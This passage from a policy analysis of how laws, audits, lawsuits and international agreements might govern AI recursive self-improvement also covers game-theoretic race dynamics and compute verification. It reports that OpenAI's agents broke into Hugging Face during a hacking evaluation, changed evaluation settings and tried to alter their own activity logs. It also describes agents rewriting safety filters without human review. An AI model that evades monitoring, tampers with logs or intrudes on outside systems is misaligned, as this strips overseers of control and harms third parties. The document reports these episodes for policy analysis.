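It is unclear whether the attack on Hugging Face would qualify. OpenAI's agents changed evaluation settings and tried to alter their own activity logs, which looks like an attempt to defeat monitoring. The evaluation tested hacking rather than deception, so the exclusion for tests may not apply. OpenAI could still argue that the episode didn't materially raise the risk of catastrophe. According to a California Legislature analysis of SB 53, late amendments limited some categories to incidents that cause harm, which makes near misses easier to leave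 out.

### Deadlines and fines at the speed of the loop

Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, or about 32 million a day. At that rate, they would make nearly 100 million decisions in the 72 hours New York allows for reporting a serious incident, and almost 500 million in the 15 days California allows. California's deadline is also a day longer than Anthropic's 14-day waiting period. A developer using the same waiting period could discover a serious incident on the day it finished training a model and still put the model to work on its successor before the report was due. All three states do require a warning within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

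Shortening the reporting deadlines would help only a little, because they run from when people notice something. In New York and Illinois, the deadline starts to run once the company knows "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. When agents in Google DeepMind's simulated conference reported cheating, nobody read their complaints until the contest had collapsed, so a legal deadline would not have started to run before then. Incident reports can help investigators and warn other companies, but they can't replace a monitor that can freeze a run.

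The state fines are tiny for companies of this size. Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $1 million about every eight minutes. Ten violations in New York would cost at most $28 million, less than four hours of that revenue. California cut its maximum fine from $10 million before its bill passed. JD Supra reports that New York's original text allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, ten times the final amounts.

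The EU's maximum fine, 3% of annual revenue, is large enough to matter. It would be about $2 billion for a company that earned Anthropic's third-quarter revenue in every quarter of the year. Fines begin on August 2, 2026, according to RiskTemplate (2026). Hill (2025), in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, says the AI Office can enforce the rules against new models from that month and against existing models from August 2027.

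### Amodei's outline for a federal law

Amodei wants federal legislation to reach much further into development. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out the five principles:

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or deploying one internally. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.
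2. **Testing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to give them roughly employee-like access.
4. **A speed limit.** A waiting period or similar rule would prevent full RSI.
5. **Pacing.** The law would also moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

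The strongest power is in the second principle, which would let the government block "internal frontier training/deployments" as well as commercial releases. This goes further than Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which proposed in June that the government be able to block or deter the deployment of dangerous models. The Decoder reports that Amodei compared that proposal to the inspections aircraft must pass. Under the newer outline, an official could stop a model before it had done any work on its successor.

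The best argument for the outline is that a voluntary promise binds only the company that makes it. Amodei says self-regulation is not a complete solution, because one company that defects could endanger the public even if all the others behave safely.

The outline leaves "unacceptable risk" undefined. Amodei also wants decisions to follow a well-defined administrative process, which would protect companies from arbitrary orders but could be slow. If a review took three months and the company could use the model in the meantime, the model might have built its successor before officials decided. A statute would have to specify whether work stops during the review.

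Amodei's proposed speed limit is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement (RSI), which no company reports having reached. It could still affect today's human-supervised research, because the waiting period would depend on how capable a model is, whether or not people are involved.

Amodei also opposes broad preemption, in which a federal law would override state laws on the same subject. In a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says a federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" that leaves states free to go further in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect a company from being sued for carelessness. Mowshowitz agrees, and would let federal law override state rules only on the specific points it already covers.

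The case for preemption is that one national rule would be simpler than fifty state rules. This argument is currently weak when applied to frontier developers. The three state laws cover only a few large companies, and they are so similar that a company can mostly comply by following the strictest. The argument would be stronger if states adopted conflicting rules about how to train models.

### Banning superintelligence or banning self-improvement

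Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would rather prohibit the most dangerous AI systems than regulate how companies build them. They introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

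In its favour, a ban doesn't need a convincing safety case, which nobody yet knows how to make for a very capable model. It would also take effect before the danger arrived, and a company under commercial pressure couldn't weaken it as it might weaken a risk assessment. The bill depends less on a definition of RSI than on its definitions of superintelligence and the precursor traits. If those traits describe systems already in use, as Reason's title suggests, the bill would ban existing products and be much harder to pass.

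In November Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban appeals because people could keep using today's AI, and companies could keep improving it, as long as they didn't hand that work over to the AI itself. It would also target the process most likely to outpace every other safeguard.

Reason describes RSI as AI that builds better AI. A ban based on a broad reading of that definition would cover what every leading developer already does. Anthropic, where Claude writes more than 80% of the merged code, would be in violation as soon as the ban took effect. If the ban covered only full RSI, it would apply to nobody, and a company could stay legal through token human approval. A workable ban would probably have to prohibit a specific act. For example, it could forbid a company to start training a successor, or to use one for research,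 unless a named person had approved it and could explain the important changes to an auditor.

### Auditing what companies say they do

Dean Ball doubts that officials could write good technical standards. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, published in Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional in early 2026, argues that such standards would more likely make safety practices worse. Ball therefore accepts that SB 53 and the RAISE Act let developers choose their own safeguards. Ball thinks the more serious flaw is that neither law provides a way to check that developers do what they say.

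Ball imagines a law that requires Walmart to publish its accounts but provides no auditors to check them. Investors would have little reason to believe the figures. AI companies are in a similar position. Within a day of OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a safety group called The Midas Project accused the company of breaking SB 53. No trusted institution could determine whether it had, so people argued about it online.

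Ball wants expert private organisations, overseen by federal agencies, to verify developers' claims about safety and security. These organisations could also report to the government on how automated research affects jobs, competition and national security. Verification might not need a statute, since an insurer could refuse to cover a developer that failed it. (Ball discloses a small stake in an AI insurance startup.) Ball estimates that company audits cost less than 0.1% of revenue on average. At that rate, a developer with $50 billion in revenue would pay up to $50 million a year, far more than METR's work at Anthropic probably cost.

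This proposal depends least on how RSI is defined, because an auditor would check whatever the company had promised, however much of the work AI did. Ball defines RSI broadly, as automated AI research and engineering, which was already under way when the essay appeared. But a company with weak promises would pass easily. Ball also warns that auditors could become too close to the industry, make entry too expensive for new companies, or treat audits as a formality.

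Illinois has since adopted part of the idea. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives auditors access to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted documents, and bars them from having financial ties to the developer, other than a fee that doesn't depend on the audit's result. These rules answer some of the questions that Ball said earlier drafts in California and New York left open.

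But the audits must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", and AI safety has no established equivalent of the accounting rules that financial auditors apply. The audits also don't start until 2028. One member of the AI Futures Project has a median forecast of May 2027 for full research automation. If that forecast is right, the first audits would come too late to check the transition.

### Directors' duty of oversight

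Some existing law applies to AI developers even though it doesn't mention AI. Delaware, where most leading developers are incorporated, requires directors to make a good-faith effort to ensure that reports of major risks reach them. Lawyers call this the *Caremark* duty, after a 1996 case. Directors can be liable if they utterly fail to set up a reporting system, or if they have one and knowingly ignore its warnings.

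In March 2026 a Stanford Law School article applied this duty to RSI. It argues that each round of self-modification can overwrite the records that connect a model's behaviour to a decision and a responsible person. If managers can't reconstruct the changes, they can't audit them or report them to the board. A company may also lose these records through its own choices, for example by turning off detailed logs to make its agents faster.

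Such claims are hard to win because courts require shareholders to show bad faith, not just carelessness. A Delaware court dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose updates hackers had used to attack its customers, because the shareholders had not pleaded specific facts showing bad faith. According to the article, the strongest case would therefore be one in which directors had been told that a design would become impossible to monitor and went ahead without adequate controls. The article also cites a McDonald's case that extended the duty to senior officers, so a chief technology officer who designed the loop could be liable too.

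No court has applied *Caremark* to RSI. The underlying duty covers any risk central to the business, so it could still apply to a developer whose staff approve every successor, even though the article's definition of RSI requires limited human gating. The larger limitation is that shareholders sue on the company's behalf after something has gone wrong, and any damages go to the company. The duty probably helps most before then, by giving a company's lawyers a reason to insist that the board receive regular reports on logs, approvals and incidents.

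### Suing over harm during development

California's case against OpenAI could test whether general law applies to AI development. The Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026) that the state considers the Hugging Face attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The attack came from an evaluation of unreleased models, so a win for California would show that a company can be liable for what its AI does before release.

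Foreseeability should become easier to prove over time. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", which would make it hard for any developer to claim that a similar attack was a surprise. Companies' risk reports could have the same effect. This may tempt companies to write less down, which is a good reason for the law to require these reports.

In a far more ambitious lawsuit, Public Citizen and other nonprofits are asking a San Francisco court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026). They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings about the danger to humanity. This case looks harder to win, because a judge would have to halt development across an industry mainly over harm that hasn't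 happened yet. The Federal Trade Commission is also using its existing consumer-protection powers to demand documents and testimony from Anthropic and OpenAI.

Courts are slow compared with the self-improvement loop. California sued four months after the attack, the same month OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, and a judgment could take years. A lawsuit can make carelessness expensive and expose hidden documents, but it will rarely stop a particular training run unless a judge grants an emergency order.

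### Staff, secrecy and proof

Incident reports in California and Illinois go to the states' emergency-management agencies. New York is creating an office in its Department of Financial Services, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the office can also make rules. New York and Illinois require large developers to pay for enforcement, so funding need not be the main constraint there. California's law has no such charge.

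Finding qualified people will be harder. METR needed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks to study one question at one company. To answer the same question at five developers every quarter, a state would need about eleven such experts working all year, and it would have to compete with METR and the developers to hire them. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that it is important to have "AI expertise that is not owned by AI companies".

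The public will see very little of what the agencies learn. In all three states, incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from public-records laws. California originally planned to make the internal risk assessments public. The public will instead get annual reports with anonymised totals, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Secrecy protects security information, but outsiders can't tell whether an agency has acted on a warning.

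Investigators will also need records of what happened inside an automated run. The EU's code calls for signatories to keep detailed safety records for at least ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The state laws set how long companies must keep unredacted versions of the documents they publish, but they don't require logs of what agents did. Without logs, a state might know that a safeguard had failed but be unable to show when it failed or which agent had changed it. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience proposes holding a copy of the logs outside the company, which would make many of these cases much easier to prove.

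### When no person chose the change

Suppose one agent rewrites a filter that keeps dangerous material out of the training data, another approves the change, and the successor later helps someone carry out a cyberattack. No employee knew about the change. Whether the company is liable depends on which law applies:

- **A state AI law.** If the framework promised that a person would review such changes, the company has broken it, and the state need not show who made the decision. If the framework promised nothing of the kind, there may be no violation.
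- **Negligence.** A court would ask whether a reasonably careful company would have let agents approve changes to that filter.
- **Directors' duty.** Shareholders would have to show that the board had no real reporting system or knowingly ignored a warning.

In each case, responsibility moves from the person who made the change to the people who decided that no person was needed. That seems fair, since they were the last people able to prevent the harm. The state laws already cover acts that no human committed, since they define catastrophic risk to include conduct by a model that would be murder or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human".

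Companies can still try to shift the blame. New York's law lets a developer argue that another "person, entity, or factor" was responsible for the harm. If the faulty agent came from a different developer, each company could blame the other. Requiring a named person to answer for each successor would at least give investigators a place to start.

### After the November elections

The Trump administration has endorsed some of these ideas without making them compulsory. Amodei writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. Trump had previously opposed "anything to control" the technology. But this endorsement doesn't give an agency the legal power to demand access, and a company that refused would not be breaking a statute.

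Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. A spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, the party's Senate leader, has said AI will be a top priority. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), strong AI legislation has become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature.

Cohen expects the administration to veto any regulation that passes, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, is more hopeful because she thinks Republicans have "seen the consequences of their inaction" and may work with Democrats on safety. Any compromise could preempt state laws in exchange for the president's support. If it also required only reports, developers could have fewer duties than they have now and no annual audit.

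Congress can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president, and the law firm WilmerHale expects it to do both, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026). A committee could demand the figures that GovAI wants companies to report, such as how often people reject an AI's recommendation on whether to start a training run. It could also ask to see, in confidence, the evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's report. Lawmakers would then know more about how automated AI development had become before they tried to define RSI in a statute.

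## Competition between companies and between countries

A federal law would bind American developers but not Chinese ones, just as Anthropic's 14-day wait does not bind OpenAI. A check can be worth having if everyone adopts it but still set back a developer that adopts it alone. Suppose two evenly matched developers each consider a 75-day waiting period that slows progress by about 17 days per generation of models. If both adopt it, neither gains on the other, but if only one does, it will be nearly three months behind after five generations. By then it may have lost customers, and its rival will still have skipped the check.

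Developers therefore tend to make their restraint conditional. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes one leading company as expecting to slow down or pause if others near the frontier did the same "in a verifiable manner". The Pacing the Frontier letter of July 2026 rests on the same reasoning. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,200 people had signed by the next day, including Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. They signed as individuals. According to The AI Daily Brief, they argue that competitive pressure keeps any company or country from slowing down alone.

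The argument is convenient for people who run AI companies because it gives each of them an excuse not to go first. Whether it is correct depends on how dangerous they think recursive self-improvement is.

### Conitzer's game

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the problem a prisoner's dilemma, a common name for it. In such a dilemma, each player does better by making the selfish choice whatever the other does, but if both make it, they end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the game theorist Vincent Conitzer examines whether the name fits.

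Two players, which could be companies or countries, each decide whether to start RSI. A player that starts gets a benefit of 1, and gets nothing from the other's RSI. Each RSI process also causes expected damage of *r*, which both players suffer in full, whoever started it. If only one player starts, it gets 1 − *r* and the other gets −*r*. If both start, each gets 1 − 2*r*. If neither does, both get 0. With *r* at ¾, the payoffs are:

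| | B starts | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A starts** | A: −½, B: −½ | A: ¼, B: −¾ |
| **A holds back** | A: −¾, B: ¼ | A: 0, B: 0 |

If B starts, A loses ½ by starting and ¾ by holding back. If B holds back, A gains ¼ by starting and nothing by holding back. Either way, A does better by ¼ if it starts. The same is true for B, so the two are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both start and each loses ½, although neither would lose anything if both held back.

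The game stops being a prisoner's dilemma at other levels of risk. Starting adds 1 − *r* to a player's own payoff whatever the other player does, so a selfish player starts whenever *r* is below 1. If *r* is ¼, both players start and each gains ½, so an agreement to hold back would make both worse off. If *r* is 1½, starting lowers a player's own payoff, so both hold back without an agreement.

### If the players share one risk

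Conitzer then supposes instead that RSI either always ends in disaster or never does, and that nobody knows which. A second RSI process would then add no risk, and if both players started one, each would get 1 − *r*.

When *r* is 1½, A loses ½ by starting now, whatever B does. A loses nothing by holding back if B also holds back, but loses 1½ if B starts. A therefore does best by matching B's choice. Both holding back and both starting are equilibria, meaning that neither player can do better by changing its choice alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt.

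| Expected damage (*r*) | If the risks add up | If the players share one risk |
|---|---|---|
| Below ½ | Both start and both gain | Both start and both gain |
| Between ½ and 1 | Both start and both lose | Both start and both gain |
| Above 1 | Both hold back | Either both hold back or both start and lose |

Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between the two versions, and compares the stag hunt to two tenants who like candles and share a duplex that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light a candle if they lived there alone, but if the neighbour is going to light candles anyway, the house is already at risk and a tenant may as well enjoy some too. They might end up doing this out of habit, because they have always lit tiny candles that gave off little heat and carry on when the shops sell only large ones. AI companies are similarly used to everyone pushing ahead with weaker systems.

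The players may also disagree about the risk. Suppose A puts *r* at ¼ and B puts it at 1½. If the risks add up, A starts and B holds back. If they share one risk, one optimist is enough to make everyone start. B expects A to start and so starts too, despite thinking the result will be terrible.

Such disagreement is likely. In October 2026, at an event run by the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which RSI would be acceptable. Suggestions ranged from fixing cybersecurity weaknesses to deeply understanding how to align far more advanced systems. Conitzer concluded that the members were imagining different outcomes. RSI might produce a stronger version of today's AI, AI that runs its own factories and robots, or AI whose thinking people cannot follow at all. Nobody seems to know how to tell which is most likely, so any value of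 *r* is mostly a guess.

The game also treats RSI as a single yes-or-no choice for each player, whereas companies are automating their research gradually. Conitzer points out that a clearly defined red line could turn this gradual process into a yes-or-no choice.

### Rewards and agreements among companies

The two versions of the game need different remedies. In the prisoner's dilemma, trust doesn't help, because a player who is certain the other will hold back still gains ¼ by starting. Something has to reduce the payoff from starting by at least that much. In the stag hunt, a player needs only enough confidence in the other. With *r* at 1½, holding back is the better choice if the other is more than two-thirds (1/*r*) likely to hold back. With *r* at 10, any chance above 10% is enough, so the more dangerous the players believe RSI to be, the less they need to trust each other.

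In Amodei's "race to the top", companies that show restraint would attract staff and customers. Amodei stresses that this doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. The approach probably works best for practices that demand little of a company and are easy to see, such as hosting embedded evaluators. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a good reputation would have to be worth more than a quarter of the whole benefit of RSI to change a company's choice. Customers and potential recruits would also have to know which companies were holding back, but most of the loop is hidden from them.

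Critics think Anthropic is in an ordinary race. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, published a statement in November titled *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

Companies could instead agree to slow down together, which is the second step in Amodei's September plan. Companies in democratic countries would set common safety standards and limits on the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

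The legal obstacle is antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to keep their best models out of research for 60 days, they would be agreeing to delay better products. A competition authority could see that as similar to a cartel limiting supply, whatever the companies' reasons. According to Lawfare, a coordinated pause raises the antitrust problem most acutely, and uncertainty about the law already discourages AI companies from working together on safety. For example, a company's lawyers may advise against a meeting even if a court would have allowed it.

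Regulators could reduce the uncertainty by publishing guidance on what antitrust law permits. Congress could also create an exemption narrow enough to stop companies from using talks about safety to divide up markets or keep out new competitors. A law that imposed the same waiting period on every company would avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would not have to agree on anything.

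Coordination on internal procedures has been easier. The White House accord that President Trump and six AI companies signed in September covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). But a company could do all three well and still automate its research as fast as it liked.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared standards

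On September 21, OpenAI proposed that the United States lead other countries in writing technical standards for frontier AI, with a focus on recursive self-improvement (RSI). One goal of OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* is to find ways for people "to remain part of the self-improvement loop". The company also wrote that nobody should pursue fully autonomous RSI until it is safe.

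Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, lists three subjects the standards could cover:

- How to measure progress relevant to RSI, and how much autonomous research takes place inside a company.
- Human oversight, including which automated research processes should trigger immediate human review.
- How to classify, track and report incidents, with common levels of severity.

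The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, would run the work with national industry bodies. It would build on the AI safety institutes of ten other countries, including Britain, Japan, India and Kenya. OpenAI compares the arrangement to those in aviation and financial stability, where countries share technical standards and keep their own legal authority.

Each government would decide whether to write the standards into law, and they would not be licences or approval requirements, so by themselves they would not stop a company from starting RSI. But companies and countries can't agree to stay below a limit that each measures differently, and today Anthropic reports a share of research work while OpenAI counts agent workdays. A common measure would help with any later agreement, including one much stricter than OpenAI wants.

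### The lead over China

The proposals make different assumptions about China, and about how far ahead the United States is.

| Proposal | Assumption about China | Assumption about the American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Race to the top | Authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first | A leading company can be careful without losing its influence |
| Agreement among companies in democracies | China can stay outside, at least at first | The lead is long enough to cover the slowdown |
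| US-led standards | Work can begin without China | None, since the standards would not slow anyone down |
| International slowdown | China might agree if the United States showed it was serious | The lead is far too short to make AI safe without a deal |

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka estimated that the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. At their current pace, Chinese companies would close the gap in three months if American companies stopped completely, in six months if the Americans went at half speed, and in about a year and a half if a 75-day waiting period cut the American pace to 84% of its current level.

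Three months is a rough estimate of America's lead over China. Raschka's calculation uses benchmark scores, and in October Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Raschka's calculation also leaves out unreleased models, which matter most for automated research. America's roughly ninefold advantage in computing power may matter more as AI does more of the research. Chinese developers might slow down too if they had fewer new American models and methods to learn from.

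Amodei wants to preserve the lead over China by restricting its access to advanced chips, while seeking to cooperate on safety. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls it essential that the United States and its allies stay ahead, because an authoritarian government could use powerful AI to repress people on an unprecedented scale. Stefan Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead is in, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter.

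Fear of a rival's AI can also be a reason to make a deal. Suppose *r* is 0.4 in the version of Conitzer's game where the risks add up. Both players start, and each gains 0.2. Now suppose each also loses 0.5 if the other gets RSI. Starting is still better for each player, but both now end up with −0.3, so both would prefer an enforceable agreement that neither starts.

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project think such a deal is probably necessary. They believe reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. They therefore argue that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, their plan is for American companies to resume, as slowly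 as they could without losing, while the government tried to slow China down.

Lifland's plan leaves little time for negotiation. With a three-month lead, a full pause beginning now would leave the United States level with China by about the end of March, and few arms-control treaties have been negotiated that quickly. China's negotiators could also wait for the lead to run out. The plan would be safer if the first step were smaller, such as a cap on research compute that used up the lead gradually, or if the ninefold advantage in computing power let American companies catch up quickly after a failed negotiation. Amodei's approach could also run out of time. If making AI safe takes many years, a lead of a few months will be too short, however well the United States protects it.

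### What governments have agreed to

Governments have so far issued declarations. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), published on September 21, lists leaders or ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. They included Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States or China.

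The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access. They want governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Convening states would not by itself stop a training run, but it would give them an agreed moment to act. The text doesn't mention self-improvement or make clear whether "deployment" includes internal use.

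Three days later, civil-society groups asked for more. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), written with the French group CeSIA and The Future Society during the UN General Assembly, urges governments to limit RSI. In *We must pressure AI companies* (2026), Mark Brakel, the Future of Life Institute's policy director, also wants companies to limit RSI immediately, until researchers know how to make it safe. He adds that governments must not give AI companies protection from lawsuits in return for their cooperation.

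The United States and China took one small step together in September, when the White House moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents alongside Xi Jinping's state visit. Amodei welcomed the move. A hotline could be very useful if, for example, an American company's agents broke into Chinese computers the way OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, because Chinese officials might otherwise take the break-in for a deliberate attack. But a hotline helps only after someone has noticed an incident, and it doesn't limit what either country may build.

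Companies also joined the Paris Call of November 9. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format. They also promise to comply with safety standards set or recognised by national authorities "across the model lifecycle". That wording could cover internal research, but the promise adds little where a national authority has set no standards.

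According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026), the Paris Call has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it. The two governments best placed to enforce a limit on frontier development have therefore signed neither declaration. The companies that did sign can ignore their promises without breaking any law, and no binding international rule limits recursive self-improvement.

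### How a rival could check

A binding rule would need a way to catch violations. If *r* is ¾ and the risks add up, a penalty just above ¼ of the benefit of RSI would deter a player that was certain to be caught. If inspectors caught only one violation in ten, the penalty would have to exceed 2.5 times the benefit. No country could easily impose that on a nuclear power, so a deal between the United States and China would depend heavily on good detection.

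Large training runs leave some evidence outside the company. They need tens of thousands of advanced chips, which only a few manufacturers can produce, and data centres that use as much electricity as a city. Inspectors can trace chip sales, compare satellite images and measure power use. This evidence is incomplete, because a data centre training a model can look much like one serving customers. Inspectors can still use it to estimate how much computing power a country has, and it makes a very large facility hard to hide.

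Better algorithms leave much less evidence. A company can run thousands of small experiments in an existing data centre, using the same chips and about the same amount of power. Chen and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that putting more computing power into running models than into training them may undermine rules based on training compute. They note that this shift is harder to observe from outside when a company feeds the results back into training. If efficiency kept improving fourfold a year, a country that froze its number of chips could have the equivalent of 16 times as much computing power after two years.

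Researchers disagree about whether progress could continue that quickly with a fixed number of chips. Chen and colleagues describe a study by Whitfill and Wu of four leading developers from 2014 to 2024. In one of its models, more research labour can make up for a lack of computing power, so AI researchers could speed up progress without more chips. In the other, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, labour can't replace computing power, and the shortage of chips holds progress back. Counting chips would cover much of what needs monitoring if the second model is right, but if the first is right, a country could keep to every limit on chips and still go through an intelligence explosion.

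An agreement that limited RSI directly would need a way to prove that a company was obeying it. Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers and found no method for showing that a training loop is not improving itself past a set threshold. Only 60 of the papers dealt with theory, limits or safety. Intelligence agencies and AI companies may have unpublished methods, but another country would need to understand a method before it could trust the results. A company's own figures wouldn't be enough either, since Chinese officials, for example, have little reason to accept Claude's estimate of how much of Anthropic's research Claude does.

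Audited compute logs would come closest, but inspectors would have to see what each job is for. American companies are already reluctant to show that to METR, and would be far more reluctant to show it to Chinese inspectors. Brakel wants governments to spend more on hardware verification, which is technology in or around the chips that could confirm how they are used without revealing the code or the model. That would help with declared data centres, but inspectors would still have to find any hidden ones.

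The limits that would disrupt companies least are the hardest for the United States and China to agree on, because they are the hardest to verify. A waiting period or a cap on research compute lets companies keep running their chips for customers, so inspectors would have to know what the chips are being used for. An order to switch off part of a data centre is much easier to check, since its power use falls, but it would cost companies and their customers far more. Until verification improves, neither country may want to pay for the only kind of slowdown that both can trust.
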